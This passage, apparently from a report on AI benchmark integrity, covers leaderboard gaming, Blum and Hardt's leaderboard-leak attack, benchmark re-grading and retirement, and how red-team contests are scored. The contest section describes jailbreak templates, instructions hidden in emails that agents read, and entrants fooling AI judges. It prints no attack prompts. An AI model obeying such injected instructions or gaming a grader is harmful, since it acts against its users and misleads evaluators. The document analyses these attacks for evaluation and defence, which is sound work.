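To see whether the data help, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model on different mixtures. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions with an AI judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam:

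| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objects that no people voted in this experiment, so it cannot show such a gain on Arena itself. That's a fair objection to the number, but some advantage on Arena is likely because questions recur. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. The MMLU results are weaker evidence that the gain was narrow, since few people would expect training on chats to improve a model's exam results.

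Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. An inactive model keeps a score based on old questions. If visitors start asking more about programming, for example, an inactive model that is good at programming will rank too low.

### Which rules changed

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address the incentive to enter dozens of versions and publish only the best.

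Arena revised its rules in 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July it began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. It also strengthened a filter for questions such as "What is your name?", which could reveal a model's identity to the voter. In September it began removing votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns.

That month LMArena also introduced a "preliminary" label for any model that a company had tested anonymously before release, which stays until the model has collected enough new votes. LMArena had originally promised the label only for companies that tested more than ten versions at once, and only until the model received 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers more models but doesn't specify the number of votes.

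Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules as they stood in October 2026. They meet some of Singh and colleagues' five recommendations:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | No. Arena gives private results only to the company, which may withdraw a version during testing |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | No fixed limit; it depends on the site's capacity |
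| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No quota. Arena may retire a model if, for example, a newer one replaces it |
| Choose models for battles fairly | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments; the scoring corrects for unequal appearances |
| List all retired models | Yes |

The rules also address the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score listed before its model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one.

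New votes reduce the effect of luck, but only gradually if the old votes still count. If a model's first 1,000 votes put it 22 points too high and the next 2,000 are unbiased, its combined score is still about seven points too high. Discarding the votes that the company used to choose the version would remove the bias. Neither method corrects the score of a version that voters prefer for the wrong reasons.

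### Separating style from substance

If voters prefer long, neatly formatted answers regardless of their content, a company can raise its ranking by producing them, even if it enters only one version. Collecting more votes doesn't correct for this preference; it only measures it more precisely.

Statistical style control tries to estimate how much of a model's success comes from style. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B is the difference between their scores, a − b. Style control adds a term:

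log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + c × (difference in style).

The difference might be in length or in the number of headings, and each feature has its own c. A computer estimates the scores and the style effects together from all the votes. It can separate them because a model's style varies, so even one that usually writes briefly will sometimes write the longer answer.

For example, suppose A usually writes more than B and wins 60% of their battles, a lead of 70 points. When their answers are equally long, A wins only 52%, a lead of 14 points. Style control would leave A with a lead of 14 points and attribute the other 56 to length.

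Arena corrects for other biases in the same way. In May 2026 it found that in one type of battle, voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias.

Style control can take away credit that a model deserves, because longer answers may contain more useful information. It also covers only the features that someone has thought to measure, so a company could switch from adding headings to flattering users. The effects of style also differ between tasks, which is why LMArena did not apply style control by default to models that search the web in August 2025.

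### How a hidden test leaks

Arena can't hide its questions from the companies whose models answer them. Other organisers use a held-out set, test items whose answers competitors never see. On Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, teams might have to predict which photographs people will like. The organiser tells each team only its score. Kaggle uses some of the answers for a public leaderboard during the competition and saves the rest for the final ranking.

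Even a score reveals something about the answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how to exploit this when every answer is yes or no:

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit whichever answer is more common in those lists.

Each surviving list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and combining the lists adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 500 random lists, the final submission should score about 58% on the public leaderboard. It would get only 50% on new items, because the competitor has learned nothing about photographs. Honest teams can cause a milder version of this problem by keeping every change that happens to raise their score.

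Kaggle limits how often teams may submit, which slows the leak. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, instead limits what each submission reveals. The organiser first chooses a margin, say one percentage point, and then does the following:

1. Publish the error rate of a team's first submission, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
2. Measure the error rate of each later submission privately.
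3. If it beats the team's published best by more than the margin, round it and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

If a team's submissions have error rates of 30.0%, 29.4%, 28.3% and 27.4%, the team sees 30%, 30%, 28% and 28%. The second and fourth submissions were improvements, but too small to publish.

The Ladder weakens the attack because a competitor can no longer tell which random lists did slightly better than chance. Even if the Ladder required no margin, only about seven of 500 random lists would set a new record, whereas the original attack could use about 250. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error grows at most with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden answers. With ordinary scores, the attack makes the error grow with the square root of k/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies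 the square root of k by ten, but the cube root of log k by only 1.26.

The right margin is hard to guess in advance, so another version of the Ladder calculates it from the data. Each submission must beat the previous best by about one standard error of the difference. Blum and Hardt ran this version on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it stops an attack comes from their proof and simulations.

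A team can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter variant that compares each submission with all teams' scores already on the leaderboard.

### Arguments for and against secrecy

An organiser can also hide how it will weigh different qualities. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a worker with two tasks who knows better than the employer which one is easier. A worker who knows exactly how each task affects pay may neglect one of them. If the worker is unsure how the tasks will be weighted, working on both is safer.

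Suppose a coin toss decides which task counts. Ten hours on one task earns either 10 or nothing, while five hours on each earns 5 for certain. The average is the same, so a worker who dislikes risk will split the time. The economists find that secrecy is most useful when the employer needs both tasks done well. But it also exposes the worker to more risk for the same total effort, so the worker may want higher pay.

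A leaderboard could use the same idea by not announcing how much programming or writing will count, but this works only if competitors can't find out for themselves. A company that can test 27 versions privately can work out what the organiser rewards, while a rival without those results has to guess. Secrecy then gives the first company an advantage instead of encouraging both to build good all-round models.

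Arena's business makes unequal access more of a concern. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena sells AI companies detailed analyses based on its visitors' votes, and that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. Customers can learn more about what voters like, and Arena depends on income from companies it ranks, though this doesn't mean a company can buy a higher rank.

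Outsiders also can't check a hidden test, so they won't notice if it contains wrong answers. SPEC, by contrast, requires testers to disclose enough for others to repeat a result. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, so others can check much of its arithmetic, but they can't check how many private versions a company tried. In the Llama 4 case, people could see what voters had been rewarding only after LMArena released the battles.

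An organiser can keep its questions secret and still be open about how companies choose their entries. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask each company to report how many candidates it tested and to provide a record showing that it fixed the list before seeing any results. A company could leave some candidates out of its report, so they also suggest testing the chosen model on data that was not used to choose it.

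## Re-scoring, versioning and retiring AI benchmarks

When an organiser repairs a task or corrects a verifier, the scores already on the leaderboard still come from the old test. A model tested in February and another tested in July may then appear in the same column although different software graded them. The organiser has five choices:

- Leave the old scores alone. This costs nothing, but readers can't tell which scores are comparable.
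- Annotate them, as SPEC did with 2,600 processor results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that benchmark "Flawed" and notes that Epoch upgraded its own harness in February 2026.
- Re-grade saved attempts. The organiser applies the new verifier to records of what each agent did, without running the agents again.
- Rerun the models. This gives the cleanest comparison but can be expensive, and developers may have withdrawn older models. SWE-bench's maintainers ran the current generation afresh in February 2026, according to Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.
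- Start a new version and keep its scores separate from the old ones.

### How removing tasks can reverse a ranking

An organiser can also drop the faulty tasks and recalculate every score from the rest. Suppose model A passes 400 of a benchmark's 500 tasks and model B passes 390. The organiser removes 60 faulty tasks, of which A had passed 55 and B had passed 20. A then has 345 passes out of 440, and B has 370.

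| Treatment of the 60 tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| Remove them | 78.4% | 84.1% |
| Repair them and rerun both models | 69% to 81% | 74% to 86% |

A's score falls because A had passed 92% of the removed tasks, compared with 80% of all tasks. B had passed only a third of the removed tasks, so its score rises. B overtakes A because A led by just ten tasks overall but had 35 more passes than B among the removed tasks.

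Whether the new order is fairer depends on why A did so well on those tasks. If A copied the solutions, removing the tasks takes away an unfair advantage. But if the 60 tasks all involved databases and A was good at databases, removing them discards evidence of a real strength. Repairing the tasks and rerunning both models would show which explanation is right, and either model could score higher.

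### Five leaderboards without their flawed tasks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI auditor that looks for faults in benchmark tasks. It reads each task's instructions and tests, and in one mode it also reads records of agents' attempts. A fault is major if the task omits or contradicts information that even an expert couldn't supply, and minor if a competent developer could work out what the task requires with some effort. Reviewers checked a sample of 25 major faults that the auditor reported in SWE-bench Verified and fully agreed with 92% of them.

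The researchers then recalculated the scores on five public leaderboards without the flagged tasks. The leaderboards were SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual, Terminal-Bench 2 and DABstep, a test of data analysis. Average scores rose on all five, and most on DABstep, where removing tasks with either kind of fault raised the average by about 13 percentage points.

Removing the flagged tasks raised scores because models had mostly done worse on them than on the others. This would happen if the tests rejected correct work, but removing any set of hard tasks would also raise scores. The researchers therefore checked whether the auditor was simply flagging tasks that agents had failed. On most of the benchmarks they checked, it also flagged a fair number of tasks that agents had passed. This makes it less likely that the auditor was just picking out hard tasks, but does not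 rule it out.

Rankings moved too. These are four of the submissions to SWE-bench Verified, each combining an agent with one or more models:

| Submission | All tasks | Without major faults | Without major or minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, with Claude 4.5 Opus | 1st (79.2%) | 1st (84.1%) | 1st (90.8%) |
| EPAM, with Claude 4 Sonnet | 5th (76.8%) | 7th (81.3%) | 13th (87.5%) |
| Warp | 11th (75.6%) | 15th (79.7%) | 4th (88.3%) |
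| Sonar, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15th (74.8%) | 14th (80.0%) | 7th (88.0%) |

The top three places stayed the same under both rules, but lower places depended heavily on which rule was used. Warp dropped four places under one and climbed seven under the other. Much of this movement reflects how close the scores were. With both kinds of fault removed, only 0.8 points, or at most four tasks, separated fourth place from fifteenth.

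A company that chose which flagged tasks to exclude could therefore improve its rank, and Wang, Bianchi and colleagues warn that developers might do this to inflate their scores. They published the evidence for every finding and recalculated scores under fixed rules, instead of offering a "cleaned" leaderboard. An organiser who wants to remove tasks can avoid suspicion by setting the exclusion rule before calculating the new ranking.

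Excluding even a few tasks makes scores harder to compare. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it has validated on its own systems. A model that passed 400 of the full 500, or 80%, would score between 79.3% and 82.6% on that subset, depending on how many of the 16 excluded tasks it had passed.

### Three re-grades of τ²-bench

τ²-bench ("tau-squared bench") tests AI agents on customer service for businesses such as an airline, a phone company and a bank. Its maintainers provide a command that re-grades saved attempts with the current verifier. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined three sets of re-graded scores and found a different result in each.

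The maintainers handled the banking tasks best. They corrected the grading in release 1.0.1, warned users that the new banking scores were not comparable with the old ones, and published the leaderboard from before and after the correction. In the attempts that Liu re-graded, some failures became passes and no pass became a failure. But the correction raised some scores more than others, so it reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among the 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

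The maintainers had been less clear about the airline tasks. Release 1.0.0 changed the criteria for passing 14 of the 50 tasks. The maintainers listed the fixes but did not warn that scores from before and after the release were not comparable. When Liu re-graded 800 older attempts by four models, 77 results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

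The telecom re-grade failed. In some saved attempts the agent had worked alone, using tools that normally belong to the simulated customer. The re-grading command identified these attempts by the agent's name, but it missed a closely related name used in four files. For those files it recreated the phone system without the customer's tools, so every saved action that used one of them failed. The command printed warnings but still produced a score. The four files' scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which points to the name check as the cause. A volunteer wrote a fix, but the maintainers had not adopted it by 3 November.

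A drop from 99% to 17% would make most people suspicious, but an error of three points would probably pass unnoticed. Liu recommends that every re-grade include a list of the tasks whose results changed, and that it stop if too many repeated actions produce a different response from the original. Each published score should also come with the verifier and task versions that produced it.

### What re-grading can and cannot recover

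Re-grading can also correct scores that were wrong from the start. Liu studied the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compared a general-purpose agent with one written for the original τ-bench airline tasks. Across nine models, the general agent trailed by 13 points on tasks that involved the airline's database. But it often ended conversations in a way that never triggered the verifier. HAL had graded only 51% of the general agent's attempts and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded those, the gap closed.

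Most of the general agent's gain came from tasks that leave the database unchanged, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require changing the database, its pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%. The re-grade applied the benchmark's rule correctly, but the rule was lenient.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a note that the general agent's scores were lower bounds, but left the scores unchanged. They also acknowledged that HAL had counted some costs twice, which affected 44 of the 94 leaderboard rows that Liu could check. According to the note, the overstatement varies from row to row, so readers can't tell which costs to halve. People who have already downloaded the data or copied a score into a paper also won't see a note on a website. Liu suggests including a list of known errors in the dataset.

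Re-grading old attempts doesn't work after some repairs. If an agent copied a solution from a project's git history, only a new attempt can show whether it could have solved the task without copying.

When a benchmark changes extensively, releasing a new version is often clearer than mixing old and re-graded scores. For release 2.0, the τ²-bench maintainers put the new results on a separate leaderboard tab and warned against comparing them with earlier ones. An organiser can make the two versions somewhat comparable by running several models on both, which shows how much harder or easier the new one is for those models.

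### When to retire a benchmark

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven grounds for retiring all or part of a benchmark:

1. Saturation: scores are close to the maximum.
2. Contamination: models have memorised the test data.
3. Statistical bias: for example, a model can score well by always giving the commonest answer.
4. Many wrong labels or answers.
5. Obsolescence: the task no longer matters.
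6. Invalid assumptions: the test no longer resembles the use it stands for.
7. Semantic drift: words or labels have changed their meaning.

They set no thresholds and expect standards to develop case by case, as in case law. Exploitation has no entry of its own, and people can easily confuse it with saturation or contamination, because all three can produce a score of 95%. They call for different responses:

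| Problem | Why scores are high | What the organiser can do |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Models really can do nearly all the tasks | Write harder tasks |
| Contamination | Models learned the tasks or answers in training | Replace the affected tasks, preferably with private ones |
| Exploitation | Models pass during the test without properly solving the tasks | Close the exploit and run the models again |

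A saturated benchmark still gives accurate scores and may remain useful for comparing smaller models. Contamination is harder to deal with, because a model retains what it has memorised in every later test, even without internet access. Exploited tasks may be sound once the organiser repairs them, so exploitation is a reason to retire a benchmark mainly when repairs keep failing or would cost more than a replacement.

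San Joaquin and colleagues want every retirement notice to give the reasons, a timetable, a replacement if there is one, and guidance on old results. They wrote two fictional notices as examples. The first would make all earlier results on the original SWE-bench invalid for comparison. The second would require users of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, to recalculate old results without the faulty tasks.

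They would also let government agencies and industry panels retire a benchmark, subject to appeal. AI companies have little reason to give up a test that makes their models look good, and the test's creators may want to protect it or may have stopped maintaining it.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Software engineers had checked 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500 of them. On 23 February 2026 it announced that it no longer reported scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting further gains. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision.

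The first was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. Another task described one bug, but its tests covered three. The auditor that Wang, Bianchi and colleagues built flagged both tasks independently.

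Those faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%. The best models were already near that practical limit, so the benchmark was close to saturation.

The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen those tasks in training, but not how many points that exposure added to their scores.

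The two problems made each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also supply the unstated details that a faulty test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included memorized information about when the software's developers had added it. Above a certain score, further gains were more likely to reflect memorization than better programming.

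OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro until better tests were available, because it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in that benchmark. Its checks were for memorised answers, so they did not cover the copying from git history that Luo and colleagues later found. An organiser who replaces a benchmark needs to check the new one for other faults as well as the one that ruined the old benchmark.

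### Two scores for ARC-AGI-3

When people disagree about which set of conditions makes a test fair, an organiser can publish a score under each set. The ARC Prize Foundation did this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals an AI model has to work out by playing. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

The foundation's standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* objected that this harness handicapped OpenAI's models. It discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised long records. With that harness, GPT-5.6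 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

In September, ARC Prize began reporting results from both a standard harness and an adapted one. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness shows how models compare when each must choose what to write down and remember, while the adapted harness shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. SPEC's base and peak results similarly separate common settings from individual tuning, but the gap between them is far smaller.

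Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Which company leads may depend on the harness. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard harness, ahead of Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably on an adapted harness, which puts it behind Astra.

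The adapted harness is an exploit only if the benchmark is meant to test how well a model manages its own notes. If the benchmark is meant to test how well a model learns an unfamiliar game, the test was at fault for discarding the model's reasoning. Publishing both scores lets readers choose the one relevant to their question, as long as each score is always reported with its harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement opened with the claim that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", which was true only with the adapted harness. ARC Prize's own results table gives one figure per model and doesn't name the harness.

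## Red-team contests and how they are scored

In a red-team contest, people or programs compete for money or rank by making an AI system break its rules, so that the system's makers can learn its weaknesses. The organiser wants every scored entry to reveal a real failure that the makers didn't know about.

When a tactic in sport or cards beats every defence, the organiser may want to ban it. In a red-team contest, an attack that beats every defence is the most valuable entry anyone could submit. The exploits that an organiser should close are those that earn points without telling the makers anything useful:

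- An entrant repeats one finding in many variants.
- An entrant concentrates on the weakest model or the easiest goal.
- An entry satisfies an automated judge although the target has not really failed.
- An entrant uses a bug in the contest's own software.

HackAPrompt, held in 2023, was an early public contest. In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic invited the public to attack its constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. The next month Gray Swan, an AI security company, opened a much larger challenge with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Gray Swan then started the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where entrants hide instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The arena first ran in late 2025 and had run five more times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

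| Contest | Targets | What counted as success | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | 3 models, 10 challenges | A prompt that still worked when the organisers ran it again | The organisers |
| Anthropic's public test | 1 protected model, 8 questions | Detailed answers to all eight questions | An AI grader, then Anthropic |
| Gray Swan and UK institute | 22 models, 44 harmful behaviours | A behaviour the entrant had not yet produced in that model | AI judges, with appeals to government experts |
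| Injection Arena, first round | 13 models, 41 scenarios | A specific harmful action, usually hidden from the user | A program and an AI judge |

### Many copies of one finding

HackAPrompt's entrants submitted a file with one prompt for each challenge, so a second way of beating the same challenge earned nothing extra. Similarly, the main leaderboard in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* counted a break, meaning a successful attack, only once for each combination of entrant, model and behaviour.

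Despite this limit, entrants still used one attack on many behaviours. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the study of that challenge, describes a template that entrants could reuse by changing only the harmful task. It worked on 58% of the behaviours for one Google model, 50% and 45% for two others, and 33% for each of two models from other companies. If all 44 behaviours counted, the template would have earned about 96 points across these five models.

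The limit also capped each entrant's score at 968 breaks, one for each of the 44 behaviours on each of the 22 models. Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts and achieved 62,000 breaks in total. Gray Swan (2025) reports that the top five entrants all finished with 924 breaks, so speed decided their order. Gray Swan had added two of the models late, so the five had probably found every break practically available to them.

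Near-copies can distort the ranking of the models too. The usual measure of a model's weakness is its attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Suppose entrants have made 2,000 attempts on a model and 20 have worked, a rate of 1%. If someone then submits 100 slight variants of a working attack and 60 succeed, the rate rises to 3.8%, although nobody has found a new weakness.

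In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the first round of the Injection Arena, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 of them successful. They removed exact duplicates by comparing a digital fingerprint of each text, but near-copies stayed in because changing one character changes the fingerprint. One participant had contributed 63 almost identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. The researchers also noticed participants who repeated a single strategy, but they saw no clearly right way to discount such attempts and made no adjustment.

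Near-copies still have some value, because an attack that works in 21 scenarios shows a general weakness. An organiser could pay in full for the first success and less for each further scenario. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a contest about image generators, rewarded variety directly. Five people checked each entry, which earned 0.2 points for each person who agreed that a safe-looking prompt had produced an unsafe image. The organisers then multiplied each entrant's total by a creativity score that rose with the variety of their prompts.

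### Weak models and easy goals

Model makers usually learn more from a successful attack on a strong model than from one on a weak model. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by rerunning 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. The Opus result rests on only 44 attacks, but the same pattern held across most of the other models.

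HackAPrompt's organisers weighted challenges by difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 10. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) explains that they also doubled the score for beating ChatGPT, because their tests before the contest had shown it to be the hardest of the three models. The hardest challenge on ChatGPT therefore carried 20 times the weight of the easiest one on another model. The weights were the organisers' own estimates, so a competitor who spotted an overrated challenge could score easy points.

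*LLMail-Inject* (2025) instead based each level's value on the results, lowering it as more teams solved the level. This corrects bad guesses about difficulty, but a team's score can fall after it has finished its work, as other teams solve the same levels. Solving order also affected the score. The first team to solve a level received its full value, the second received 95% of that, and so on down to a floor of 75%.

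Every break was worth the same on Gray Swan's main leaderboard. Entrants needed about 15 attempts per break on Llama 3.3 70B, the least resistant model, and 68 on a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most resistant. Yet they made 110,000 attempts on the Claude model and only 76,000 on Llama, probably because repeated breaks were limited, so someone who had finished with an easy model could gain points only on others. The contest also offered a $300 bounty to the first person to break a given model on all the behaviours released in one wave.

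Both Gray Swan contests hid the models' names. The Injection Arena also gave each participant a different set of false names for the models and listed them in a different order, so that participants did not all start with the same model.

### Entries aimed at the judge

Before its public test, Anthropic ran a private bounty on an earlier version of the classifiers. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and nobody succeeded. But VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that most of them exploited the grading instead of simply trying to get past the safeguards. Some reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others drew out very long answers, hoping something in them would earn credit.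 Anthropic's researchers concluded that "attackers tend to target a system's weakest component", which here was the evaluation.

Entrants who can resubmit freely can benefit from a judge's mistakes. If an AI judge wrongly accepts 1% of worthless entries, and its errors are independent, an entrant who submits 200 of them has an 87% chance of getting at least one accepted. HackAPrompt allowed 500 submissions a day. Gray Swan banned automated tools, which at least makes mass submission tedious.

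The public test ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions about chemical weapons. A Claude model graded each answer by checking whether it shared enough detail with an answer from a model that had no safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got through all eight questions, and all four finished in the last two days. Anthropic then reviewed their methods and judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

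The grader also made mistakes that hurt entrants. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if the grader had run again. Most of the affected people resubmitted. After the test, Anthropic fixed the errors and re-graded the entries of the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

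The Injection Arena relied less on an AI judge's opinion. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the specified action, such as marking a particular email as read, so a persuasive reply was not enough to pass. An AI judge then scored the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it concealed what had happened, and every score had to exceed 7 out of 10. The organisers based this threshold on earlier contests and did not test it on data from this one.

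Some entrants write the harmful text themselves and have the model repeat it. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* contest excludes such entries by requiring the model to generate most of the harmful content. An attack can also succeed by luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. HackAPrompt runs each prompt again before scoring it, which filters out some of these lucky results.

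### What an organiser should leave open

Early in Anthropic's public test, a bug in the interface let people advance through the levels without getting past the classifiers. Those passes weren't evidence of how well the safeguards worked, so Anthropic could reasonably disregard them. The rules of Gray Swan's *Machine in the Middle* contest prohibited attacks on the company's own systems. An organiser may still want reports of such bugs, but can reward those reports separately.

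Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the test, even as people found ways past them. In normal use, it would try to block a new attack quickly. Doing that during the test would have given later entrants a harder target than earlier ones and made the results hard to interpret.

AI companies can fix the weaknesses after the contest. Dziemian and colleagues gave AI companies the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full data to two government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked against Qwen and failed against every closed model. CAISI, a US agency, says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security tests.

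The organisers of the Injection Arena planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round, so that entrants could not keep scoring with old attacks on old targets. The first round offered $40,000 in prizes, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 for Gray Swan's October 2026 relaunch.

### Appeals and changes during a contest

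In the 2025 Gray Swan challenge, AI judges gave an instant verdict and entrants could appeal for a human review. The UK institute handled all appeals. If an appeal succeeded, the entry kept its original submission time, so nobody lost a prize that depended on speed because of an AI judge's mistake.

The organisers changed several things during the four weeks. They released new behaviours every week, as planned, and raised the prize pool when Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined as sponsors. On 2 April, four days before the end, Gray Swan (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) had become a co-judge. The organisers also added OpenAI's o3 late in the contest. Entrants had practised for weeks by then, which may have made o3 look weaker than it was. The Injection Arena had a similar problem with GPT-5.1, which joined for the last wave.

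After the contest, the researchers applied a stricter AI judge before turning 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark. Using two standards makes sense because entrants need a quick verdict to keep working, but an attack in a benchmark will affect many later scores.

Two days into its public test, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different entrants won the two prizes, and Anthropic then paid another $25,000 in total to the other two who had passed every level. Willison had criticised the earlier bounty for its all-or-nothing goal, because a technique that works on only some of the questions still reveals a gap. The extra payments partly met that objection, but nobody was paid for passing seven levels.

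Changing what counts in a contest can upset entrants. In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, the organisers privately told a few teams that they could format responses in capital letters, although the rules forbade it. They later apologised to all the teams and said they were looking for a compromise, in *Scoring rules, start time of the Evaluation phase, and other information* (SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF, 2024). Enforcing the written rule would have hurt the teams that had relied on the advice, and ignoring it would have been unfair to the rest. Organisers can avoid this problem by publishing every ruling to all teams at once.

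GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, reserves the right to change the judging criteria for its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* at any time without notice. This lets it close a scoring exploit immediately, but entrants can't be sure that work they have already done will count.

### Penalties for wrong answers in the AI Cyber Challenge

Red-team contests rarely penalise failed attempts. GSMA used an entrant's success rate only to break ties. This is sensible, because a failed attack does the makers little harm and entrants have to experiment.

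Wrong answers lowered a team's score more in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built AI systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source software. In ordinary work, a developer would have to check every report from such a system.

The organisers therefore weighted each type of submission by how much of a developer's time it would save, or waste if it was wrong. According to *SoK* (2026), a patch earned the most points, proof that a flaw existed earned fewer, and a verdict on an existing security alert earned the fewest. AI was changing too fast for the organisers to perfect the design in advance, so they kept revising it. For the semifinal, they restricted the environment in which the teams' systems ran. The final had fewer teams, and each had its own budget and ran its own computers.

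The scoring also went through several versions. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report by one of the competing teams, gives the final one:

challenge score = accuracy multiplier × (flaws found + patches + alert verdicts + bundles).

A bundle links a proof, a patch and a verdict for the same flaw. Wrong patches and wrong verdicts lowered a multiplier applied to everything the team had earned on that challenge. Teams also lost points for submitting several patches for the same underlying flaw.

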